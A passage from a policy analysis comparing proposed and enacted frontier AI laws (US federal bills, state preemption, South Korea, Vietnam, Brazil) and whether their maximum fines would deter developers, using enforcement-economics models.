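Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the **MONITOR Act** on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They give no amount for the fines. A violation would be easy to prove, since the government would only have to show that the developer released the model without approval. Officials would make the difficult judgement about safety earlier,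 when deciding whether to approve the model.

Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the **SAFE AI Act** on 19 November and later a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

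*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties but gives no amounts. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could have sought compensation from OpenAI. Liability grows with the harm, so it could exceed any fine after a disaster, but it would add little if a breach happened to harm nobody.

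Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the Act's biggest problem.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the **Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act** in September 2025. It would bar companies from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The penalty is usually reported as at least $1 million a day. If that is correct, a judge could not go below that amount for a small company or a minor lapse, and a start-up that deployed a model ten days before joining the programme would owe at least $10 million.

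The **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act**, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw AI that exceeds human abilities in most functions or could threaten humanity, and would suspend advanced AI development until regulators set safety requirements. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, the government could break up companies that violated the law, and executives could go to prison for decades. Unlike a daily fine, these penalties would threaten a company's existence. But prosecutors would have to prove that a system was superintelligent, and a jury might hesitate to imprison someone over a disputed definition.

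In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticises the draft for letting outside evaluators certify themselves and for requiring the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would decide "without deference" to the Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which supports the RAISE Act 2.0, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

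Hashim says the draft has good provisions on security, containment failures and automated research, but his article does not describe its fines. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation. The legislation would let the government block unsafe models and might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Casar replied that slowing down was not enough.

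The FRONTIER Act, its June draft and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill all set fines as fixed daily sums, not as a share of revenue. The accounts of the other proposals do not mention revenue-based fines either.

### Which state laws Congress would override

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 senators tried to block state regulation of AI for ten years. Fearing that the measure might break the Senate's budget rules, they made it a condition of federal broadband funding, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Amodei called a ten-year ban "too blunt", and the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1.

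The administration then tried to act without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one relied on financial pressure. Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, threatened a lawsuit, and a group of 23 attorneys general, including the District of Columbia's, separately objected to pre-emption. Broadband Breakfast reported that the effort had stalled in the courts by June.

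| Proposal | State laws it would override |
|---|---|
| Senate moratorium, 2025 | Most regulation of AI, for ten years, in states that take the broadband money |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically on developing AI models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, with no end date |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Much the same as the July FRONTIER Act, plus state orders suspending a model because of catastrophic risk |
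| FRONTIER Act, revised | Only laws less strict than the federal one |
| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | No stricter state laws |

The June draft would have affected state laws well beyond frontier safety. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Trahan's office named two other California laws it would affect. AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of SB 942 require them to mark AI-generated content. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could also override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

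The July bill is narrower, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says it targets those three laws. AB 2013 would probably survive, because the bill overrides disclosure duties only where they concern catastrophic risk. California's suit against OpenAI could also continue, because it relies on general unfair competition and nuisance laws. SB 53's whistleblower protections could apparently survive too, since the clause does not mention whistleblowers.

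The clause might even allow the toughest state measures. It covers transparency, audits and incident reports, but does not mention a ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model or a limit on computing power, so a state could argue that it was still free to enact these. Anthropic's draft would partly prevent this by barring states from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

Another dispute would be over the word "new" in the July bill, which stops states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new because they were in force before the federal law. The sponsors' summary supports the opposite reading, but a judge would give more weight to the text.

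The pre-emption clause has no delayed start, so it would apply on enactment, while the federal duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. During that year, California might be unable to enforce SB 53's framework duty, and no equivalent federal duty would be in force. A court might also strike down the federal disclosure duties, for example because they compel companies to speak. The bill does not make pre-emption depend on those duties surviving, so states could lose their laws without a federal replacement.

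In return, a state that is now limited to $1 million or $3 million per violation could sue for $1 million per violation per day once it had opted in. But it could no longer add its own duties on these subjects when a new danger appeared.

The revised bill avoids most of these problems but creates a new one, because someone must decide which law is stricter. California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident is clearly weaker than a 72-hour deadline. A state law that has a lower fine but requires an extra audit is harder to compare. Developers could go to court over each duty separately, which would delay enforcement.

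### Who objects, and how far the bills have got

Supporters of pre-emption say companies need one national standard. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, warns of a "chaotic patchwork" of state laws, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, backed the June draft. The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, because New York and Illinois copied most of their duties from California. It would be stronger if New York passed the RAISE Act 2.0, with its own examiners and limits on computing power.

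Opponents fear losing existing state laws in exchange for federal duties that might prove weaker. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, criticised the June draft's pre-emption clause. Ted Lieu and the other Democrats who lead a House commission on AI said the draft could not be "the basis for productive dialogue". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, liked its focus on catastrophic risk but thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

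In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws. Narrowing the clause that overrode those laws won over some critics in July. Public Knowledge endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to a release on Capitol Releases.

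Committee jurisdiction also caused delay, alongside pre-emption. The June draft touched the work of as many as eight House committees, so it was split into 11 bills, in addition to the FRONTIER Act. The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but by mid-September none of the bills had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress could combine the bills for a vote in December.

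The midterm elections gave Democrats less reason to trade away state laws now, because they expect a majority in January. In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through a bill of their choosing before the new Congress met, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers, and Trahan prepared to proceed without Obernolte. Incidents such as the Hugging Face attack also made it harder to argue for weakening the laws already in force.

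Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, as Sanders has said he will do with his ban. Without waiting for legislation, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. The July FRONTIER Act would have given them at least a year.

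Democrats will still need Republican votes. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto. A bill that leaves stricter state laws in place would therefore need the signature of President Trump, whose order tried to deter states from passing such laws.

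## South Korea, Vietnam and Brazil: three other ways to set the maximum

South Korea already has a national AI law, with a maximum fine of about $21,000, while Congress is debating fines of $1 million a day. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, sets no maximum. In December 2024, Brazil's Senate approved a bill with a revenue-based fine, but the bill is not yet law. Like the EU AI Act, all three texts place stricter duties on riskier systems, but none has fines close to the Act's maximum of 7% of worldwide turnover.

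### South Korea: 30 million won

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about US$21,000 according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three breaches that carry it:

- failing to give users advance notice that they are dealing with AI
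- failing to appoint a local representative, if a foreign company is large enough to need one
- failing to comply with a corrective order from the Ministry of Science and ICT.

Cooley adds refusing a government inspection.

The main safety duties are missing from this list. Article 32 requires safety measures for "high-performance" AI, and Articles 33 to 35 cover "high-impact" AI, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. If a developer neglected these duties, the ministry would first have to order it to correct the breach, and could fine the developer only if it ignored the order. When writing the order, the ministry would have to judge whether a safety measure was good enough, which is much harder than proving later that a company disobeyed.

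Many of the details came in an enforcement decree that the ministry put out for comment in November 2025. According to AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*, the decree applies the safety duties to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. The EU's threshold is 10^25, not 10^26 as the article states, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have safety duties in Europe but not in South Korea.

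The decree also settled which foreign companies need a local representative, who answers the government's questions and is responsible for safety reports. The US government's International Trade Administration gives three tests, and meeting any one of them is enough:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year
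- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over three months.

Revenue here determines who must appoint a representative but does not affect the fine. For a company that barely passes the first test, the maximum fine is 0.003% of its revenue.

### The grace period and the 2026 amendment

The ministry does not yet impose even this fine in ordinary cases. In its release on the *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, it promised a grace period of at least one year, so fines could begin in late January 2027 at the earliest. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* calls the period "multi-year", which would be right only if the ministry extends it.

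The law firm Shin & Kim says the grace period also covers investigations and corrective orders. This matters more than the delay to fines, because the safety duties depend on those orders for enforcement. The International Trade Administration mentions exceptions for unusual cases, but for most companies, compliance with the safety duties has been close to voluntary throughout 2026.

A bill introduced on 27 July 2026 would split the duty to label AI-generated content, which the current law applies equally to every AI business. Model developers would mark output in machine-readable form, and companies that build products on those models would label it so that users can recognise it, according to Simmons & Simmons. This would make it clearer who is responsible for a missing label. But the finable breach that Chambers lists concerns advance notice, so a company that left out a label would probably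 be fined only if it then ignored an order to add one.

### Did the small fine help, and does it matter?

A low maximum gives companies less reason to fight a law, so South Korea's small fine plausibly helped the Act pass. The government has been open about not wanting to burden companies. The ministry's priority is to boost industrial growth rather than to punish companies, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026). The IAPP article notes that the government even renamed the law's oversight body from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee. This evidence is indirect, because these sources describe how the government carries out the law, not why legislators voted for it. The Act's support for industry may have mattered as much.

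Defenders of the law can reply that the fine is the least important sanction. Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* describes a system that puts corrective orders before penalties, and Cooley notes that the ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety. A company whose service is suspended for a month could lose far more than a fine of 30 million won.

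This reply holds only if companies obey suspension orders. A company that ignores one faces the same maximum fine of 30 million won, which a company with 10 billion won a year in AI revenue earns in little more than a day. Unless the ministry can fine it repeatedly, the company would lose less money by staying online. Under the FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day.

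Large companies may obey anyway, because few would want a public fight with a government that also buys AI, funds research and regulates their other products. That pressure is probably strongest on domestic companies and weakest on foreign developers with few staff or assets in the country. The law partly addresses this by requiring a local representative, but the fine for not appointing one is also at most 30 million won.

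### Vietnam: the percentage that disappeared

Reports about fines in Vietnam's AI law conflict because the penalty clause changed several times in late 2025. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets no maximum fine, either as a sum or as a percentage. Article 29 makes violators liable to administrative or criminal penalties, depending on the violation's severity, and leaves the government to set the details of the administrative penalties.

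A draft dated 6 October, *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), had no percentage either. But the bill that the science minister, Nguyễn Mạnh Hùng, presented to the National Assembly on 21 November set the maximum for breaching Article 11 at 2% of the organisation's revenue in Vietnam in the previous year, or 2% of its worldwide revenue for a repeat offence, according to CafeF's *Đề xuất phạt tới 2 tỉ đồng với hành vi dùng AI* (2025). The maximum was 2 billion dong (about $78,000) if the percentage came to less than that or the organisation had no revenue. The same maximum applied to every other breach.

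The table applies each text to a hypothetical company with revenue of 1 trillion dong in Vietnam and 100 trillion dong worldwide. The last row shows a decree that sets fines under a different law.

| Text | First serious breach | Repeat offence |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, 6 October 2025 | Left to other laws and the government | Left to other laws and the government |
| Bill, 21 November 2025 | 20 billion dong ($783,000) | 2 trillion dong ($78 million) |
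| Law, 10 December 2025 | Left to the government | Left to the government |
| Decree 401, November 2026 | 200 million dong ($7,830) | 200 million dong ($7,830) |

The November bill would have been much harder on foreign companies than on domestic ones. For a repeat offence, the maximum would have risen a hundredfold for the company in the table, but not at all for a Vietnamese company that earned all its revenue at home.

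Legislators passed the law 19 days after the minister presented the bill. MLex's *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties* (2025) reports that nearly 91% voted in favour, and that the final text dropped one of the four risk levels as well as the revenue-based penalties. The Assembly's science committee had complained that unclear criteria for classifying risk made companies worry about liability, and that checks before release would raise costs and discourage investment (CafeF's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực trí tuệ nhân tạo*). Dropping the revenue-based penalties fits those concerns, although the committee's reported comments were about the checks and not the fines. Vietnam's National Assembly seldom rejects a government bill, so this one would probably have passed with those penalties included.

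### What Vietnam's government has filled in

The government defined the duties quickly. The law requires providers to classify their own systems by risk, notify the ministry of any that are medium- or high-risk, and assess high-risk systems before use. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and inform the authorities. Decree 142, which took effect on 1 May 2026, sets out how to classify systems. It covers AI models only when they are part of a particular system, according to VnEconomy's *Phân loại 3 mức độ rủi ro của hệ thống AI* (2026). The classification rules therefore don't apply to a general-purpose model until someone builds a product on it.

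A prime ministerial decision of 30 June then listed the high-risk systems, which span six sectors and include surgical robots, software that decides on loans, and 31 kinds of transport system. According to Simmons & Simmons, most systems must comply by 1 March 2027, and some existing ones in health, education and finance by 1 September 2027.

The government does not appear to have set any fines for breaching these duties. Decree 401, issued in November 2026, sets maximum fines for the "digital technology industry" of 200 million dong for organisations and half that for individuals. But it enforces an earlier law on that industry, and the AI law repealed that law's chapter on AI. VietnamPlus' *Fines of up to 200 million VND for violations* (2026) lists fines for breaches such as withholding data from an industry database or lying in an application for subsidies for an AI data centre. None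 of the listed breaches would cover a company that skipped the safety assessment of a surgical robot. VietnamPlus gives the decree's start date as 22 November, but Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) gives 22 December.

Decree 401 still suggests what fines under the AI law might look like. When the ministry consulted on it, the city of Hai Phong warned that 200 million dong might not deter large technology groups, and Tay Ninh province proposed a percentage of revenue. According to VnEconomy's *Cần rà soát lại mức phạt tối đa 200 triệu đồng*, the drafters refused to change the maximum because 200 million dong was already the most that the general law on administrative violations allowed for this sector, and offenders would also have to hand over their illegal profits.

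So the government may have less freedom than the AI law implies. If the general law also limits fines for AI, the government could not bring back the 2% maximum by decree; legislators would have to authorise it. Legislators are considering a revision of that law that would raise the highest fine for organisations to 3 billion dong, with a separate maximum for each sector (SGGP's *NA to scrutinise laws on data security, e-identification and authentication*). That is 15 times the maximum in Decree 401, but only about $116,000.

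Another Vietnamese decree does base a maximum fine on revenue: 5% of the previous year's revenue for unlawfully transferring personal data abroad, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. An AI company could therefore face a far larger fine for unlawfully sending its users' data abroad than for skipping a safety assessment.

Until a decree on AI fines arrives, the law's other sanctions matter more. Officials can ask for a dangerous system to be suspended or recalled, and must publish their decisions on penalties. If a high-risk system causes damage, the organisation using it must compensate the victim even if it followed every rule. It can then recover the money from the provider or developer only if they have agreed to this. A hospital buying a surgical robot would be wise to insist on such an agreement, though a hospital with little bargaining power may not get one. The agreement would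 also give the robot's maker a financial reason to prevent accidents.

### Brazil: a percentage with a low ceiling

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced Brazil's Bill 2338 in 2023. The original bill limits the fine to R$50 million per violation in total and, for a private company, to 2% of revenue, so the lower figure applies. The revenue is what the company's group earned in Brazil in its last financial year, excluding taxes. Brazil's general data protection law has almost the same formula. News reports usually give the bill's maximum fine as R$50 million per violation or 2% of revenue, which makes it sound like the European rule, under which the higher figure applies.

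| Group's revenue in Brazil | 2% of that revenue | Maximum fine per violation |
|---|---|---|
| R$500 million | R$10 million | R$10 million |
| R$2.5 billion | R$50 million | R$50 million |
| R$10 billion | R$200 million | R$50 million |
| R$50 billion | R$1 billion | R$50 million |

Above R$2.5 billion in Brazilian revenue, the maximum fine stops rising, so the largest group in the table would risk only 0.1% of its Brazilian revenue. Counting only revenue from Brazil also protects foreign developers. A developer with R$100 billion in worldwide revenue, including R$500 million from Brazil, would face at most R$10 million, or 0.01% of the total. But the bill sets the limit "per violation", so how officials count violations could matter as much in Brazil as in California.

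The original bill has other sanctions that could cost a large company more than the fine. The authority could suspend the development, supply or operation of a system, temporarily or permanently, and forbid a company from processing certain databases. It could also issue a warning, publicise the violation, or bar the company from official testing schemes for up to five years.

### The argument over scope, and where the bill stands

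Brazil's Senate received nearly 200 amendments to the AI bill. The main dispute before the vote was over passages that would have required AI systems to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation. The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, removed some passages to get a deal between the government and the opposition, Brasil de Fato reported. The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024. Its duties depend on how a system affects people's lives and fundamental rights (Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024)).

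The penalty clause helps explain why the bill's scope was so contentious. The same maximum applies to any violation, so a vague duty to combat disinformation could have carried a fine of R$50 million. A cautious platform might then have suppressed lawful posts. Civil liberties groups see the same danger in Canada's Bill C-34.

The bill's official description has also expanded, from the "use" of AI in the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023) to its use, development and promotion in the version before the Chamber of Deputies, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025). The Chamber also inherited a dispute over copyright, because the Senate's text would make developers pay for protected works they use in training.

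The Chamber received the bill on 17 March 2025. Its special committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September that year, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). As of early December 2026, the Chamber does not appear to have passed it. If deputies amend the text, it must return to the Senate, so the fine could still change.

### What a legislature gains and gives up

South Korea's legislators set a low maximum fine, which helped them get duties and a responsible ministry into law early. Companies also know the most they can be fined for a breach. If the maximum proves too low, legislators can raise it by changing one number instead of writing a new law, but that may be hard once companies expect a low fine.

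Vietnam's legislators left the maximum to the executive, which spared them an argument about the amount and lets the government adjust it by decree without waiting for a vote. But they also gave up their say on how serious a breach of the AI law is. The ministry that supervises AI is also responsible for promoting it, so it has little reason to hurry the decree. Canada's AIDA fixed its main maximum fines and left the duties for later. Vietnam did nearly the reverse. Its list of high-risk systems came four months after the law took effect, but after nine months there still seem to be no fines.

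In Brazil, legislators will vote on the percentage themselves, and the pending bill gives companies early warning. But until it passes, the bill cannot make anyone report an incident or assess a system. Delay also weakens the fine, because inflation reduces the value of the R$50 million limit every year. The limit most affects the largest companies, which a revenue-based fine is meant to reach.

South Korea's approach has achieved more than Brazil's so far because its fine, though smaller, backs a binding duty, while Brazil's is still in a bill. Its advantage over Vietnam's is less certain, because both countries rely mainly on orders to correct or suspend a system. South Korea's ministry could start issuing such orders routinely in 2027, and the hardest test would be a foreign developer that chooses to pay 30 million won rather than comply.

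## What one breach would cost under each law, and whether that deters

A developer's choice between complying and risking a fine depends on how large the fine could be, how likely the developer is to have to pay it, and what the developer would gain from the breach. For the same breach, the highest maximum fine in these laws and bills is more than 40,000 times the lowest.

### Thirty days outside a safety framework

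The table shows what one breach would cost an invented developer if every law and bill were in force. The developer has $30 billion in yearly worldwide revenue and spent $500 million on the computing power to train its latest model. Its safety framework promises outside tests before any release, but it releases the model untested and finishes the tests 30 days later, so it fails to follow its framework for 30 days. This is its first violation.

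| Law or bill | Status, December 2026 | Maximum fine | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | In force | $900 million | The lapse must also breach the Act's duty to assess and mitigate risks, through intent or negligence |
| Canada's AIDA | Died in 2025 | $900 million | Only for a "high-impact" system, which regulations had yet to define |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | $50 million | Only after harm or an imminent threat to the public |
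| FRONTIER Act, July text | In committee | $30 million | None |
| New York's RAISE Act 2.0 | In committee | $30 million | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Replaced | $10 million | None |
| Brazil's Bill 2338, original text | In the Chamber of Deputies | R$50 million (about $10 million at five reais to the dollar) | Needs an equivalent duty, and R$2.5 billion of revenue in Brazil |
| California's SB 53 | In force | $1 million | $30 million if each day counts as a violation |
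| New York's RAISE Act, current text | Starts January 2027 | $1 million | As in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts January 2027 | $1 million | As in California |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force, with a grace period | $21,000 | Only if the developer ignores a corrective order |
| Vietnam's AI law | In force | No amount set | Waits for a decree |

The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act are missing because their sponsors have not announced amounts. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill punishes a different breach, which is deploying a model without joining a federal testing programme.

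The developer earns about $82 million a day, so the European maximum equals 11 days of revenue. The maximum equals about nine hours of revenue under the FRONTIER Act, 18 minutes in California and 22 seconds in South Korea. From January, the same lapse could cost $1 million in each of three American states, for a total of less than an hour of revenue.

Actual fines are also more likely to fall short of the maximum under the European law than under the others. The largest GDPR fine, imposed on Meta, was about a quarter of the legal maximum. The same share here would be $225 million.

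### The same breach by a developer with no revenue

Now suppose the developer has no revenue. It has spent $2 billion on AI over three years, including the same $500 million on computing for the model, and it releases the model for free.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | $50 million | The maximum depends only on the computing cost, but the fine still requires harm or a threat |
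| RAISE Act 2.0 | $30 million | The developer has spent more than $1 billion |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | €15 million | The fixed sum applies because it is higher than 3% of nothing |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | $10 million | The developer has spent more than $100 million on computing |
| AIDA | C$10 million | The fixed sum applies, as in the EU |
| South Korea | $21,000 | The maximum is the same for every company |
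| SB 53 and the current RAISE Act | None | The framework duty starts at $500 million in revenue |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably none | Its duties fall on large developers, as in California |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | None | The framework duty requires more than $50 million in revenue |
| Brazil's Bill 2338 | None | The lower figure applies, and 2% of nothing is nothing |
| Vietnam | No amount set | Waits for a decree |

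Even a developer without sales can gain a lot from cutting corners, because investors pay for its prospects. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that investors valued xAI at $80 billion in March 2025, about 800 times its annualised revenue. If an early release raised such a valuation by 1%, the owners would gain $800 million, 16 times the highest fine in the table.

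### The deterrence condition

Call the company's gain from a breach G, the fine F, and the probability that the company ends up paying it p. The expected penalty is then p × F. A company that cares only about its average profit will comply if p × F is greater than G, so the fine deters the breach only if

F > G / p.

If one breach in four leads to a fine that survives appeal, the fine has to be more than four times the gain to deter the breach. The economist Gary Becker made this kind of calculation the basis of the modern economics of law enforcement in 1968. Polinsky and Shavell's dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of* (2008) surveys the large literature that followed and traces the idea of dividing the gain by the probability of a fine back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789.

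Suppose the untested model adds $5 million a day to the developer's profit. Releasing it 30 days early is worth $150 million. With a one-in-four chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed $600 million to deter the early release. The next table shows how likely punishment must be for each fine to deter it. For comparison, the table includes a developer that saves $500,000 in staff time by not writing up its tests.

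| Fine | Early release, gain of $150 million | Missing paperwork, gain of $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $900 million (EU maximum) | 17% | 0.06% |
| $225 million (a quarter of it) | 67% | 0.2% |
| $50 million (SB 1047) | Never deters | 1% |
| $30 million (30 daily fines) | Never deters | 1.7% |
| $1 million (SB 53) | Never deters | 50% |
| $21,000 (South Korea) | Never deters | Never deters |

"Never" means the fine is smaller than the gain, so the company profits from the breach even if it is certain to pay. A $1 million fine may be enough to get documents published on time, but on these numbers it cannot make a developer hold back a profitable model.

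A daily fine deters a breach only if it exceeds the company's daily gain, because the total fine and the total gain both grow with the length of the breach. A company that is fined $1 million a day and gains $5 million a day is $4 million better off each day, whether the breach lasts a week or a year. If the chance of punishment is one in four, the daily fine would have to exceed $20 million to deter the same breach.

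The example counts only a month's profit as the gain, which is probably too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a company that delays a release for further testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. A month's lead could be worth more than that month's sales.

Three adjustments change the result, the first of which is for the delay before payment. If the developer pays the full European maximum six years after the breach, and could earn 10% a year on the money meanwhile, the fine is worth about $508 million on the day it decides whether to release early. The probability of a fine needed to deter the early release then rises from 17% to 30%.

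Mistakes by courts also weaken deterrence, because some guilty companies escape the fine and companies that might be fined even if they comply have less reason to do so. In Polinsky and Shavell's version of the formula, p is the probability of detection, and the fine needed is G / p divided by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. If courts wrongly clear 20% of the guilty companies that come before them and wrongly fine 10% of the innocent ones, the fine needed in the example rises from $600 million to $857 million. Courts are more likely to make such mistakes when deciding whether mitigation was "adequate" than when deciding whether a document is missing.

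The third adjustment lowers the fine needed to deter a breach. If the authority can take back the gain on top of the fine, the company loses F + G when caught, and the condition becomes F > G × (1 − p) / p. At a one-in-four chance of being caught, the fine needed drops from $600 million to $450 million. In its suit against OpenAI, California asks for profits as well as penalties.

### Removing the gain or charging for the harm

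A breach is unprofitable if F > G / p. The fine can instead be set to make the company bear the harm it can be expected to cause. If that harm is h, the fine should be h / p, whatever the company gained. The company then commits the breach only if it gains more than others lose.

If skipping the tests raises the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point, the expected harm is $1 billion. With a one-in-four chance of punishment, the fine should be $4 billion so that the expected fine equals the expected harm. No law in the comparison allows that much. Even the EU's 7% maximum, which applies only to prohibited practices, would be only $2.1 billion.

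Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, argue that penalties should generally be based on the harm rather than the gain, because officials make mistakes. If a company gains $1,000 from a breach and officials estimate the gain at $950, a $950 penalty leaves the company $50 ahead, and it will commit the breach whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. A similar error in measuring the harm matters little, because the penalty still far exceeds the gain.

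They illustrate this with a million people whose gains and harms each range from $1 to $100. Errors of up to $1 in measuring both reduce social welfare by 32% if penalties are based on the gain, and by less than 1% if they are based on the harm. Even with errors of up to $25 in measuring harm, harm-based penalties reduce welfare by only 4%.

For frontier AI, the error in measuring harm could be far larger than that. If officials thought skipping the tests raised the chance of the accident by 0.01 percentage points instead of 1, the expected harm would be $10 million. That is less than the $150 million gain, so on this theory the developer should skip them. Nobody can yet show which estimate is right. A legislature that has already decided a test is worth doing can avoid the question by aiming to make skipping it unprofitable, with a wide margin in case it underestimates the gain.

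By the same calculation, SB 1047's main fine would have deterred less because it was tied to harm. Suppose one untested release in a hundred leads to harm or an imminent threat. Even if the state always won in those cases, the expected penalty would be 1% of $50 million, or $500,000. To deter the early release with such a fine, California would have needed a maximum above $15 billion. A fine for the breach itself can be much smaller because officials can impose it in the other 99 cases too.

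Polinsky and Shavell give this as one reason to punish the dangerous act, and companies' limited assets as another. Penalties for actual harm are better when people can't estimate the danger in advance but can measure the damage afterwards, which is also true of much of AI. Together, these points favour both fines for skipping the test and compensation if something goes wrong.

### Why not simply set enormous fines?

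In Becker's theory, doubling the fine and halving the number of investigations leaves the expected penalty unchanged and saves public money. The cheapest policy would therefore be the highest possible fine with little enforcement, but legislators have good reasons not to go that far.

Officials and judges hesitate to impose very large fines. People tend to think that a penalty should match the gravity of the act, so a huge fine on the few companies that get caught seems unfair, and much of the burden falls on shareholders and customers who had no part in the decision. This reluctance can reduce both the size of the fine and p, the probability that the company pays it, because p includes the chance that the fine survives an appeal. Suppose a $300 million fine has a 60% chance of being paid and a $900 million fine only 15%. The larger fine lowers the expected penalty from $180 million to $135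 million. A company that stood to gain $150 million from the breach would be deterred only by the smaller fine.

A uniform maximum can also weaken marginal deterrence, the incentive to choose the less harmful of two breaches. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same maximum of $1 million a day applies to a late report on a new model and to a departure from the safety framework. If officials used the maximum for both, a developer that was already late with a report would save no money by being careful in other ways. The lists of factors that decide the actual fine are meant to prevent this, but they work only if the maximum is higher than the fines for minor breaches.

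Companies may also treat the fine as a price. Under the basic theory, anyone who gains more than the fine may commit the act and pay. That is tolerable for a late filing, but it makes less sense for a duty meant to prevent a catastrophe, where legislators want compliance rather than revenue. Companies are more likely to treat a fine this way when it is small, fixed and predictable, because they can budget for it. Higher fines for repeat offenders help a little. In New York, ten violations would cost at most $28 million, which is still less than a fifth of what one early release earns in the example.

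### When the company cannot pay

A fine or a damages award cannot take more than a company has. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 therefore treats an accident that would create a $100,000 liability exactly as they would treat one that would create a $30,000 liability. A utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, because it stands to lose only $100 million. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

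The shortfall can make a company skip precautions that are well worth their cost. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets has a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion accident, and a $150 million precaution would reduce that chance to 9%. The precaution would save society $1 billion on average. It would save the developer only $20 million, which is 1% of its assets, so the developer would skip it.

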